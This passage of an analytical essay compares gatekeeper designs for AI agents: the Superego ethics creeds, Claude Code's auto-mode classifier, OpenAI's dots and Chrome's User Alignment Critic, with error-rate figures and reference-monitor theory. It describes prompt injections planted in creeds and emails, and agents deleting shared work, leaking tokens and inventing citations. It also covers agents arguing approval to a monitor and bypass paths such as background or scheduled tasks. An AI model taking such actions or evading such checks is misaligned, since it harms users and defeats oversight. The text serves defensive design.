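A rule has no effect unless the gatekeeper retrieves and uses it. When Watson and colleagues loaded 28 creeds for a complicated picnic, the assistant used only a few of them and justified its choices by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" creeds that did not exist. Those explanations might have led a user to think the system was being especially thorough.

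The researchers suggest limiting the number of active creeds. This would help the model focus on them, but someone would have to choose which rules to leave out. ShieldAgent's grouping of rules by action seems better for most of an assistant's work. The system retrieves the payment rules for every action it recognises as a payment, however the assistant describes it. For the few rules that must never fail, a designer can avoid retrieval by building the check into the tool. The payment tool would then check the £200 rule each time it runs.

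Rules about values, such as not misleading a friend, are harder to retrieve because they could apply to almost any action. Every check could include a short list of these rules, but this would take more computing and probably cause more false alarms.

### Whose ethics the database stores

The Etzionis divide values into those that communities enforce through law, such as the bans on theft and murder, and those they leave to each person, such as whether to give to charity. Various kinds of guardians would enforce the first group, and an ethics bot would follow its owner's wishes on the second. The Superego has a similar split between its floor and its creeds. Watson and colleagues warn that without a floor, a personal AI could amplify its user's worst impulses, including self-harm and radicalisation.

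One objection to an ethical floor is that somebody has to write it, and it is often unclear what its rules should forbid. The Superego's floor draws on the work of SaferAgenticAI.org, an initiative in which some of the researchers take part. One AgentHarm request asked for a blog post accusing a company of spying on people. The benchmark classifies this request as harmful, but the Superego allowed it on the grounds that the user might have evidence and that a blanket refusal would be too censorious. The benchmarks reviewed by Hong and colleagues also conflict. One requires an agent to ask permission every time it shares private information, while another requires it to share or refuse depending on the social setting.

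A short, public set of minimum rules, limited to preventing serious harm, would leave less to disagree about. It could ban defrauding strangers, a choice that Gwern's principle of mental sovereignty would leave to the user. Watson and colleagues accept that nobody has yet found a way to design such a minimum that is acceptable across cultures. Many choices also fall between law and private taste. Misleading a friend about Saturday, for example, is usually legal, but the rule on it affects the friend, who has no say in setting it.

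### Who may edit the rules

Watson and colleagues showed that the Superego's protection depends heavily on who controls the text it follows. They hid an instruction in a test creed that told the Superego to override requests on a certain topic and have the assistant write a poem about trees. The Superego followed the instruction at first. After several attempts in quick succession, it treated them as suspicious and refused, which the researchers saw as a promising sign. But when they edited the floor to allow such overrides, it immediately followed the instruction again. A defence that starts only after several attempts, and that one edit can remove, gives little protection against someone with a harmful aim.

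The marketplace makes this a practical problem because users would install rules written by strangers. A creed for vegan cooking could contain an instruction to forward receipts to an outside address. Code could reduce the risk by letting creeds restrict the assistant but never give it new instructions or permissions. The gatekeeper would then ignore the instruction about receipts, and a bad creed could at worst block too much.

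The Etzionis think that people should have the final say over guardians and be able to switch them off, but "people" could mean an assistant's user, its maker or a thief with the user's password. One solution, suggested by the governor's two-key rule, is to make the most important rules the hardest to change. A user might be able to add a restriction immediately but have to confirm on a second device, or wait a week, to remove one. The maker might have to make any changes to the floor publicly, and a digital signature could reveal changes by anyone else.

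The assistant should have no permission to write to the database, even when it has learned something useful. If the user always approves payments to the same gardener, the assistant can propose adding the gardener's account to the approved list. The user should see the account number and payment history before agreeing, because a forged invoice could have started the pattern.

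## Claude's auto mode: a gatekeeper measured against human approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a programmer's files, runs commands and calls outside services. It originally asked for approval before each command or file change, and Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these requests. People who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to the requests, a problem the company calls approval fatigue. Programmers could also turn the requests off, but then nothing checked Claude's actions.

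Auto mode, launched in March 2026, hands approval of Claude's actions to a second model. By then, Anthropic's internal incident log included several overeager actions. Claude had misread an instruction and deleted work from a shared server, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database.

### From the safe list to the reasoning check

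Suppose a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug and "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a code project). Claude first reads the project's files. Reading changes nothing, so it is on a fixed list of safe tools and needs no review. Claude then edits a file in the project folder. This edit also skips the gatekeeper, because the programmer can inspect and undo it with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code.

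Next, Claude lists the branches on the shared server, picks out the ones that look old and writes a command to delete them. This command goes to the gatekeeper, as do most other commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. A fast filter first gives a yes or no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the command, the same model receives the same text again with an instruction to reason before deciding. Most actions pass the fast filter and skip this slower check.

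The reasoning check evaluates what an action would do, regardless of how Claude describes it. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the gatekeeper evaluates the script's contents. Here the gatekeeper blocks the command because it would permanently delete shared work, no exception covers it, and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Claude then looks for a safer approach. After repeated blocks, control returns to the programmer.

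When Claude delegates work to a second agent, that agent receives Claude's instruction as if a user had written it, so every task looks authorised to the gatekeeper. Anthropic therefore has the gatekeeper check each task before Claude hands it over, while the gatekeeper can still compare it with the user's actual request. When the second agent finishes, the gatekeeper reviews its full list of actions in case a web page or file hijacked it.

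### Rules in ordinary sentences

Most of the gatekeeper's instructions are the same for every customer, but customers can change three slots. The "environment" slot lists the servers, websites and storage that the gatekeeper should trust. In the March version, the default list contained only the project's own repository. The block rules slot has more than 20 rules by default, covering actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, turning off logging and skipping a required review. The exceptions slot covers harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise catch, such as installing software the project already lists as necessary.

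Customers write these entries as ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* now divides the block rules into hard and soft ones. A hard rule applies even if the user asks for the action. An exception or a request that describes the exact action can override a soft rule. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises Claude to overwrite the project's shared history, because that is what force-pushing means, but "clean up the repo" does not.

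The default list has grown a good deal since March. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* includes rules against Claude approving its own code changes, disabling a test that protects security, and sending keystrokes to its own window to change its permissions. Some of these rules are so specific that an agent has probably tried what they forbid.

### What the gatekeeper does not read

Before each check, software removes Claude's messages and tool results from the session record. In the March design, this left the gatekeeper with only the user's messages and Claude's actions.

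Anthropic hides Claude's messages from the gatekeeper so that Claude can't persuade it to make a bad decision. To finish a task, an agent may claim, for example, that the user "implicitly approved" an action earlier. Anthropic also hides tool results, because hostile text usually arrives in them. If a file contains a planted instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address and Claude tries to follow it, the gatekeeper can block the action without seeing the file, because the user did not ask Claude to send passwords there.

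Anthropic also tested giving the gatekeeper more or less information. When the gatekeeper also received Claude's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives Claude more room to influence the decision. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

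Hiding this text limits what the gatekeeper can check. If Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the gatekeeper can't determine whether Claude found it in a search or made it up. It also can't detect a harmful plan that shows only in Claude's reasoning while each action looks innocent. Anthropic addresses this second problem with separate monitoring of the reasoning.

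Later versions give the gatekeeper some of the missing facts without exposing it to strangers' text. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether any exists and gives the gatekeeper the result. Some delete commands name their target only through a variable, a label that stands for a folder. If the gatekeeper cannot determine which folder that is, it blocks the command until Claude writes out the full path.

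The gatekeeper can also lose an instruction it has received. At every check, it searches the session for messages such as "wait until I review before deploying", but compaction can remove these from a long session. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent lost her instruction to wait in the same way. Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule for any restriction that must hold, because Claude Code applies those rules before it runs the gatekeeper.

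### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless real actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

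The reasoning check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught.

Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous and overeager. The fast filter flags about 85 of the 995 harmless actions and misses an average of about 0.3 dangerous ones. After the reasoning check, only about 4 harmless actions remain blocked, but the average number of dangerous actions that get through rises to 0.85. Roughly half of the final blocks are therefore correct. If the assistant does this much every month, about 10 dangerous actions will get through in a year, compared with 60 without a gatekeeper.

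A false alarm does little harm in auto mode because Claude usually finds another way to do the task. A designer might therefore prefer to use the fast filter alone for actions that are rare and hard to undo. It would let through about 4 dangerous actions a year instead of 10, but would block 85 harmless actions a month if it covered everything the assistant does.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from so few cases. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true miss rates that fit such a result:

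$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, 9/52, *n* is 52, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range is about 9% to 30%, so the number of dangerous actions that get through in the example could be from about 0.5 to 1.5. For the 1,000 synthetic leaks, the same formula gives a narrower range of 4.4% to 7.3%.

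The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they are not the random sample of overeager actions that the formula assumes. They exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a gatekeeper to catch. The false-positive rate has a similar limitation, since Anthropic's staff may use Claude Code differently from its customers.

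### Why most misses concern consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gatekeeper correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of code changes awaiting approval), the gatekeeper treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the gatekeeper's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

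The request to "clear out my inbox" is ambiguous in the same way, and a more detailed list of dangerous actions would not show what the user has authorised.

Continuous learning could make this worse if the gatekeeper could also read records of past sessions. After six months, the records might hold hundreds of approvals, and nearly any new action would resemble one of them. The gatekeeper could mistake last week's permission to delete newsletters for permission to delete a folder of receipts. It is safest to treat an old approval as covering only the same action on the same kind of item, but the assistant would then have to ask for permission more often.

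### What 1,053 people approved

Anthropic warned in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August it compared auto mode with people who were not trying to be especially careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and approved or refused Claude's requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

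They refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The full breakdown follows from the figures Anthropic published:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each tester had reviewed every command alongside auto mode, together they would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. People and the gatekeeper therefore seem to miss some of the same things, as different language models do.

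Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Even the early refusal rate was low, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of why testers approved so many dangerous commands. Some of them may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, also observed that many people had been saying yes mostly without thinking.

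By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. People may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous, but they clearly read plans more closely than single commands. An assistant might therefore get more useful answers by asking a few questions about whole tasks than by asking about every step, though the experiment did not test this.

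### How far to trust the comparison

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. A programmer whose own work was at risk might read each command more carefully. Anthropic also does not report how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a few, the 89% would mostly reflect how auto mode handles those few.

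The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas auto mode's misses in March were mostly about whether the user had consented. People have an advantage in judging consent because they know what they meant. Someone who asked for a tidy inbox knows whether they wanted the receipts deleted, but this helps only if they read the approval request before accepting it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because fewer interruptions make its agents more useful. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. It also designed the comparison and published it in the post that announced the new default. However, an outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, and Anthropic has published unflattering figures, including the 17% miss rate. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, wrote attacks to defeat auto mode and found an overall miss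 rate of 12%, which fell to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the gatekeeper. An independent repeat of the tester study, with people working on their own projects, would be more convincing than any of this evidence.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for how much harm Claude had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

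These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't establish which mode has the lower rate of harm across all sessions. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. The real flagging rates could equally favour auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work. The data make the tester study more believable, but they aren't enough to conclude that auto mode caused the difference in harm.

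### From coding to email and money

Auto mode launched in March as a research preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. In August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Anthropic had also turned it on by default in Claude Science, an app that runs code and calls connected services.

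Auto mode has since become the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which is based on a check of the software on November 12. Unattended sessions and those set up for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval. Company policies may take longer to change. In InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode*, Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, says that most governance documents still list a human as the approver.

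Claude's apps now do much of what a personal assistant does. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude updates its memory during conversations and can send email and manage calendars in Microsoft 365 if an administrator allows it. Since November, some US users have been able to link their bank accounts and ask questions about their money.

Anthropic says its August data are specifically about Claude Code. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that outside security experts tested the automatic check for the browser version, but it gives no error rates. It advises users to supervise Claude closely, or switch back to manual approval, for work involving money, messages sent in their name or important files. These tasks make up most of what people would want a personal assistant to do. The guide also lists actions that Claude may not take in the browser under any setting, including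 purchases and permanent deletion of email, so the user does not have to rely on the gatekeeper's judgment for those.

The finding about human approval probably applies to personal assistants too, at least in part, because approval fatigue isn't specific to programmers. A personal assistant's requests may be easier to judge, though, since "send $84 to the electricity company" is easier to understand than a line of code. Even so, a user who carefully checks the amount could still approve a payment to a forged account number.

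The gatekeeper's error rates are less likely to carry over to a personal assistant. The gatekeeper can do without tool results when checking code because a dangerous command is often recognisable from its text. With payments, a gatekeeper of this design would never receive the email that could distinguish a real electricity bill from a forged one. It would have to block both payments or rely on a trusted program to supply the missing information, such as whether the account is on the user's approved list. Claude Code already lets an organisation's own software attach such information to a tool result for the gatekeeper to read.

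Mistakes are also harder to undo outside a code project. Auto mode lets Claude edit project files without review because version control can restore them, but an assistant can't take back an email once a friend has read it.

Auto mode's block rate held steady within a session, but the published tests do not show what happens when the assistant learns over months. Hiding Claude's messages and tool results from the gatekeeper should keep many of Claude's saved beliefs away from it, so a note that the user loves speed would be less likely to sway both models. But the gatekeeper now also reads CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that Claude loads. This helps when the file contains a rule such as "never force push", but a false permission in the file would reach both models.

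## OpenAI's dots and Chrome's critic: a separate check on consumer assistants

OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, already combine several parts of the gatekeeper design in a consumer product. Each dot works around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists the two safeguards most relevant here: Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences and work as a small personal ethics database, and a separate check that runs before a dot acts.

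### Permissions, sign-ins and approvals

A new dot can use only its own virtual computer. Voorhees, who tried one in launch week, found that it asked for access to other tools when a task needed them. Before a dot can use a Mac, its owner has to grant permission on that Mac.

Suppose a user tells a dot to "pay what I owe and clear out my inbox", and it finds the $84 electricity bill. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a security news site, quotes OpenAI's help pages on how the dot gets access. With website access set to "Always ask", the dot asks before it opens the electricity company's site for the first time, then asks to sign in. If the user keeps passwords in 1Password, they pick the saved login there, check the web address and approve, and the model never receives the password.

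OpenAI designed dots to ask again before a payment or booking. For the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password, the user has to take over. The user could therefore approve the $84 payment with one click if the dot pays on the company's website, but would have to make a bank transfer themselves.

The sign-in approval lasts until the website's session expires. If a user approves it on Monday, the dot may still be signed in on Thursday when a forged email arrives, and no login request will prompt the user to check what the dot is doing. The user can end the session early by clearing the site's cookies in the dot's browser. The password protection doesn't cover a password that the user pastes into the chat or keeps in a document, so an overeager dot that came across one could presumably use it.

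OpenAI's examples of actions that need approval or a takeover don't include deleting email. A user might add a Custom Rule such as "archive old mail, never delete it". The rule would be most reliable if code in the email tool enforced it.

### What a dot remembers

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with context from the user's ChatGPT memory and learns how they like to work. The launch announcement describes this as continuous learning from feedback. The dot could learn by saving text or by updating the model's weights, but saving text seems more likely. Dots run on an existing model, GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, and the memory features of commercial chatbots usually work through saved text, as Dobson (2026) explains in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*.

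A dot's work can also affect weights by a slower route. On personal plans, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" lets OpenAI train its models on a dot's actions and on data from connected apps. Lessons from one user's dot could then reach everyone through a later model, though OpenAI can test that model before releasing it.

OpenAI says users currently cannot view, delete or directly modify individual dot memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing between ChatGPT and the dot, but the dot keeps what it already has. Caswell (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that ChatGPT's profile of a user can include things the user never typed, and that OpenAI admits users can't see all of it. Deleting a chat does not erase the memories ChatGPT derived from it, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026).

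For the user, this removes much of the safety advantage of learning through text. OpenClaw's owner can open a file, find the note "prefers speed" and delete it. A dot's user can tell it that it's wrong, but can't confirm that the old note is gone. Since December 2, an Activity view has shown each step of a dot's tasks. A user might see there that the dot chose a "quick" check for an important job, but wouldn't see the memory that caused the choice.

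### A critic that never reads the web page

Google has described the gatekeeper for its browser agent, Gemini in Chrome, in more detail. The agent can click, type and fill in forms for the user. A planning model reads each page and proposes the next action, so any text on the page, including a stranger's review or an advertisement, could mislead it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google trains this model on known attacks and directs it to favour the user's instructions over the page's text. A classifier also scans every page for planted instructions. Parker still considers the planner inherently vulnerable because it has to read untrusted pages.

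Google therefore added the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini. The critic decides whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action, never the unfiltered page. If it vetoes an action, it sends feedback and the planner tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Claude's auto mode hides web pages and files from its gatekeeper for the same reason.

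In the inbox errand, suppose a planted line in an email tells the agent to buy $500 of gift cards, and the planner proposes the purchase. The critic receives only a description of the action, such as "buy gift cards, $500", and not the attacker's wording. It compares that description with the user's request, "pay what I owe and clear out my inbox", and rejects the purchase.

A forged electricity bill for $84 would probably still get past the critic, because paying it fits the user's goal. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context, but argues that its task is also simpler.

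Parker claims only that the critic's isolation prevents web content from poisoning it *directly*. The planner still chooses the action that the metadata describes. If the metadata can include free text, such as a payment reference, a hijacked planner might pass some of the attacker's words to the critic. Limiting the metadata to fixed fields, such as the website, action type and amount, would leave far less room for this.

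### Agent Origin Sets

Chrome also limits where the agent can take information. Browsers normally prevent one website, or "origin", identified roughly by its web address, from reading another's data. An agent that moves freely between a user's accounts could defeat this protection, for instance by reading a bank balance and typing it into a form on a stranger's website.

In Google's full design, each task has two lists. The agent may read origins on the first list, and may both read and act on those on the second. A gating function, which is also isolated from untrusted web content, decides whether a website is relevant enough to join either list. If *R* is the read-only list and *W* the list of sites where the agent can also act, the permitted flows of data between different sites are

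$$F = \{(a,b) : a \in R \cup W,\; b \in W,\; a \neq b\}$$

Suppose the user is signed in to 30 websites. An unrestricted agent could carry data from any of them to any other, along 30 × 29 = 870 possible routes. The errand needs only the webmail site and the electricity company's payment site, where the agent has to act, and perhaps a help site that it only reads. That leaves four routes. A hijacked agent could still misuse those four, but it could not reach the user's bank, medical records or photographs.

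The browser can enforce part of this by withholding text from the model. Chrome hides embedded frames, such as advertisements, from the agent if they come from unlisted sites. An agent could also leak a secret by writing it into a web address and opening that address, so a fixed check restricts the addresses the model composes to known, public ones.

Origin Sets do little to prevent leaks through email, because an agent with access to a webmail site can send a message to anyone. If an attacker plants an instruction to forward the user's receipts to a stranger, the agent can follow it without leaving the approved site, so the critic or the user would have to stop the email.

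The first version was also simpler than the design. It tracked only the list of sites where the agent could act, so it did not yet separate reading from acting. Parker expected to adjust the system after seeing how it affected real tasks.

On top of these limits, Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. However, Parker writes that the agent "will try to" pause before purchases, payments and messages, which suggests that a model has to recognise these actions. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, makes the stronger claim that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Google may have improved the system in the eight months between the two posts, but the later one is aimed at business customers and gives fewer details.

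### What the user wants and what is right

The critic checks whether an action matches the user's goal. An ethical check would ask whether the action is acceptable, including to people who never agreed to it. The two often give the same answer, but not always:

| Proposed action | "Does this match what the user wants?" | "Is this right?" |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the real electricity bill | Allow | Allow |
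| Send the user's savings to a thief | Block | Block |
| Tell a friend about their surprise party when they ask about Saturday | Block | Allow, under a strict honesty rule |
| Book tables at three restaurants, then cancel two at the last minute | Allow | Block |

In the restaurant case, harm occurs without an attacker or a malicious user. Someone asks for a good table on Friday but isn't sure where to eat, so the assistant books tables at three restaurants. The user is delighted, but two of the restaurants each lose a table's business for the evening.

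Continuous learning could turn this into a habit. An assistant that learns from its user's reactions gets praise for securing a table but no feedback from the restaurants. It might book three tables every week, and a check on the user's intent would approve every booking because each one serves the user. The drift could continue for years without the critic making an error by its own standard.

Other harms could get through the same way. An assistant might forward a friend's message about an illness to the user's boss to explain an absence, or write fake reviews for the user's shop. If the user were a fraudster, scam emails to pensioners would match the user's goal. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* classes phishing and scams as human misuse, separate from AI acting against human values or intent. A gatekeeper that checks only the user's intent addresses part of the AI problem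 and almost none of the misuse.

A considerate user can narrow this gap with a Custom Rule such as "never hold more than one reservation for the same evening", but a fraudster would not write such a rule.

Starting with intent makes sense because the user's request gives the critic something definite to compare an action with, whereas people disagree about what is right. OpenAI argues that rules cannot capture every value because there is no single moral norm. An ethical check would also need more information. To recognise the emails to pensioners as fraud, it would have to read them and know who was sending them, which would weaken its isolation.

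Both companies also build protections into the assistants' own models. OpenAI, for example, teaches its models core safety values, which may be enough to stop an obvious fraud. But when the separate check covers only intent, ethical judgment is left to the assistant, and a second opinion is most useful when that judgment fails. An ethical floor like the Superego's, enforced separately from the intent check, could cover the worst cases.

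### Tests and published figures

Google tests Chrome's defences with automated systems that build malicious websites in a closed environment and try to mislead the agent. They start with attacks written by security researchers and use language models to produce variations. Google tracks how often the attacks succeed so engineers can see whether a change has made the browser safer. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives the success rate or says how often the critic blocks something the user wanted. Google offers up to $20,000 for verified breaches of the agent's security boundaries, which should reveal some flaws but doesn't measure how common they are.

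OpenAI's help pages describe the remaining risk to dots in words, not as a measured rate. According to those pages, its defences against prompt injection reduce the risk of unwanted actions, "but they do not eliminate it". Trębacz and colleagues measured the miss rate of OpenAI's coding reviewer, which can't be used as a dot's error rate with bills and email.

Both companies rely on several defences at once, so outsiders would need to know how often those defences fail together. In an invented example, a page scanner misses 10% of attacks and a critic approves 20% of the resulting actions. If their errors are independent, 2% of attacks reach the user for confirmation. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, and if the user did the same, 1.7% of attacks would succeed, so the confirmation step would stop very few. If the critic instead approved half of the attacks that got past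 the scanner, because the two models tend to miss the same attacks, 4.3% would succeed. Only a test of the whole system could show the real rate.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that at the launch Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invited people to delegate work to a dot as they would to a chief of staff. But Xcelcor advises users to review their website permissions, password connections and training setting before approving a login, and to read the Activity view once a week. Few people would supervise a trusted chief of staff that closely, and many will probably not supervise a dot that closely either.

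OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section headed "You're always in control". Approving an action gives users useful control if they understand it, but it can also shift the blame for a mistake onto someone who had little chance of preventing it. A dot's user can't read the individual memories behind a request. If one of those memories leads the dot to propose the wrong payment and the user clicks "approve", the record shows that the user consented but not why the dot proposed it. When Xcelcor checked in December, OpenAI had also not published a list of the websites that support the new sign-in.

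Requiring the user to take over is a better safeguard than asking for approval, because the user can't make a bank transfer by absent-mindedly clicking "yes". It also gives them a fair share of the responsibility, since they enter or check the details themselves. But a forged bill can still deceive them, and the dot saves them less work.

*With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid* (Wright, 2026) criticised the product's friendly appearance. OpenAI launched the cartoon-like assistants after reports that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. That history doesn't show that dots are unsafe, and their design does limit what they can do alone. But a cuddly character may make people less suspicious of its requests, and Dobson argues that memory already encourages users to see a personality in a chatbot. A company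 that relies on users' caution as a safeguard has some responsibility not to weaken it.

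## Who can switch the gatekeeper off

A gatekeeper's error rates matter only while it is running and the assistant's actions pass through it. Computer security has had a standard for this since 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) assumed that an attacker might be a legitimate user already running programs on the machine. Anderson therefore proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may access.

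A reference monitor must meet three requirements. It must always be invoked, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security system. It must be tamper-proof. It must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed all three. It suspended its memory checks whenever it did work for a user program, security testers had repeatedly broken into it, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse.

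A neural gatekeeper can meet the first requirement if ordinary code blocks every action that lacks its verdict. It can only partly meet the second. The assistant can't alter weights on a server it has no access to, but misleading text in the gatekeeper's input can still change the verdict. It can't meet the third, because even a small language model has billions of weights, and nobody can work through them to show how it will judge every possible payment. Testing can't show this either. Anderson made the same point about "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system. If they fail, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

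The access layer can be much smaller. A programmer could check every line of a short program that releases a payment only after the gatekeeper approves it. That would guarantee that each payment had been approved, but not that the approval was correct.

### Actions that never reach the gatekeeper

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how well real controls meet the first requirement. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as calling an outside tool, starting another program or opening a network connection directly. They compared eight designs, from no control to one in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

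Five of the 15 paths bypass every control placed outside the kernel. One is a background program that keeps running after the assistant's request has finished. A gatekeeper might approve "run the backup script" but not monitor what the script does an hour later. Another is a task that the assistant sets the computer's scheduler to run in the middle of the night.

To test this, the researchers replayed a fixed set of 15 actions and compared each control's log with a record from the kernel. No language model took part, so every run was the same. One design combined the agent's built-in permission checks with a gateway, a program that inspects traffic to outside tools. This combination checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading stored credentials, took effect unchecked.

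ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight actions and stopped one, but missed the eighth and all seven tool calls. Together, the two designs would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. But a kernel-level control captures much less of an action's meaning. It can detect that a program opened a certain file or contacted a certain address, but not that the program was paying a bill.

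The tests used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the others rest on analysis. An action also counted as checked if the control made any decision about it, right or wrong. The results suggest that a designer should try to close paths as well as monitor them. Two of the gateway designs blocked direct network connections, which stopped both test actions that relied on them. If the access layer holds the only password to the user's bank, a background program that bypasses the gatekeeper cannot log in.

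### Users who turn the checks off

Many users turn off permission checks. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses them. It also found that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. Nearly half had written standing permissions for shell commands, many broad enough to allow almost any command, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

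These figures describe programmers before auto mode became the default, and some of the sessions may have run in a sandbox. But they show how much a gatekeeper's protection depends on people leaving it on. Suppose a gatekeeper misses 17% of dangerous actions, and a quarter of all dangerous actions occur while it is off. The overall miss rate is then 0.75 × 17% + 25%, or about 38%. Halving the gatekeeper's miss rate would reduce this to 31%, while halving the share of dangerous actions that bypass it would reduce it to 27%.

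A low false-positive rate therefore makes users safer as well as less annoyed, because people have little reason to remove a gatekeeper that rarely interrupts them. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. OpenAI says its reviewer stops coding sessions for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode does.

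Old permissions can also stay in force after the reason for them is gone. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code suspends standing permissions that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because commands covered by them would never reach the gatekeeper. The permissions apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic calls this filtering "best-effort", since no list of dangerous permissions can be complete.

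### Operators who loosen the rules

The operator is the company that runs the assistant, or an employer that manages it for staff. An operator can weaken a gatekeeper without switching it off, and the user may see no difference.

An organisation using Anthropic's Claude Code can add its own servers and storage to the gatekeeper's list of trusted locations. Even if each addition is sensible, after a year the list may include a folder that an outside contractor can read, and copying a confidential file there would look routine to the gatekeeper. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for the whole organisation or add their own hard deny rules.

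The maker of a consumer assistant has even more control, because it can replace the gatekeeper's model or instructions on its own servers overnight. It might do this to cut computing costs or because customers complain about blocked purchases. Publishing the rules would reveal some of these changes. So would testing the gatekeeper on the same set of dangerous actions after every update and publishing the share it misses. Users would also need evidence that the published version is the one in use. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the program it is running, could provide that evidence.

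### Settings within the assistant's reach

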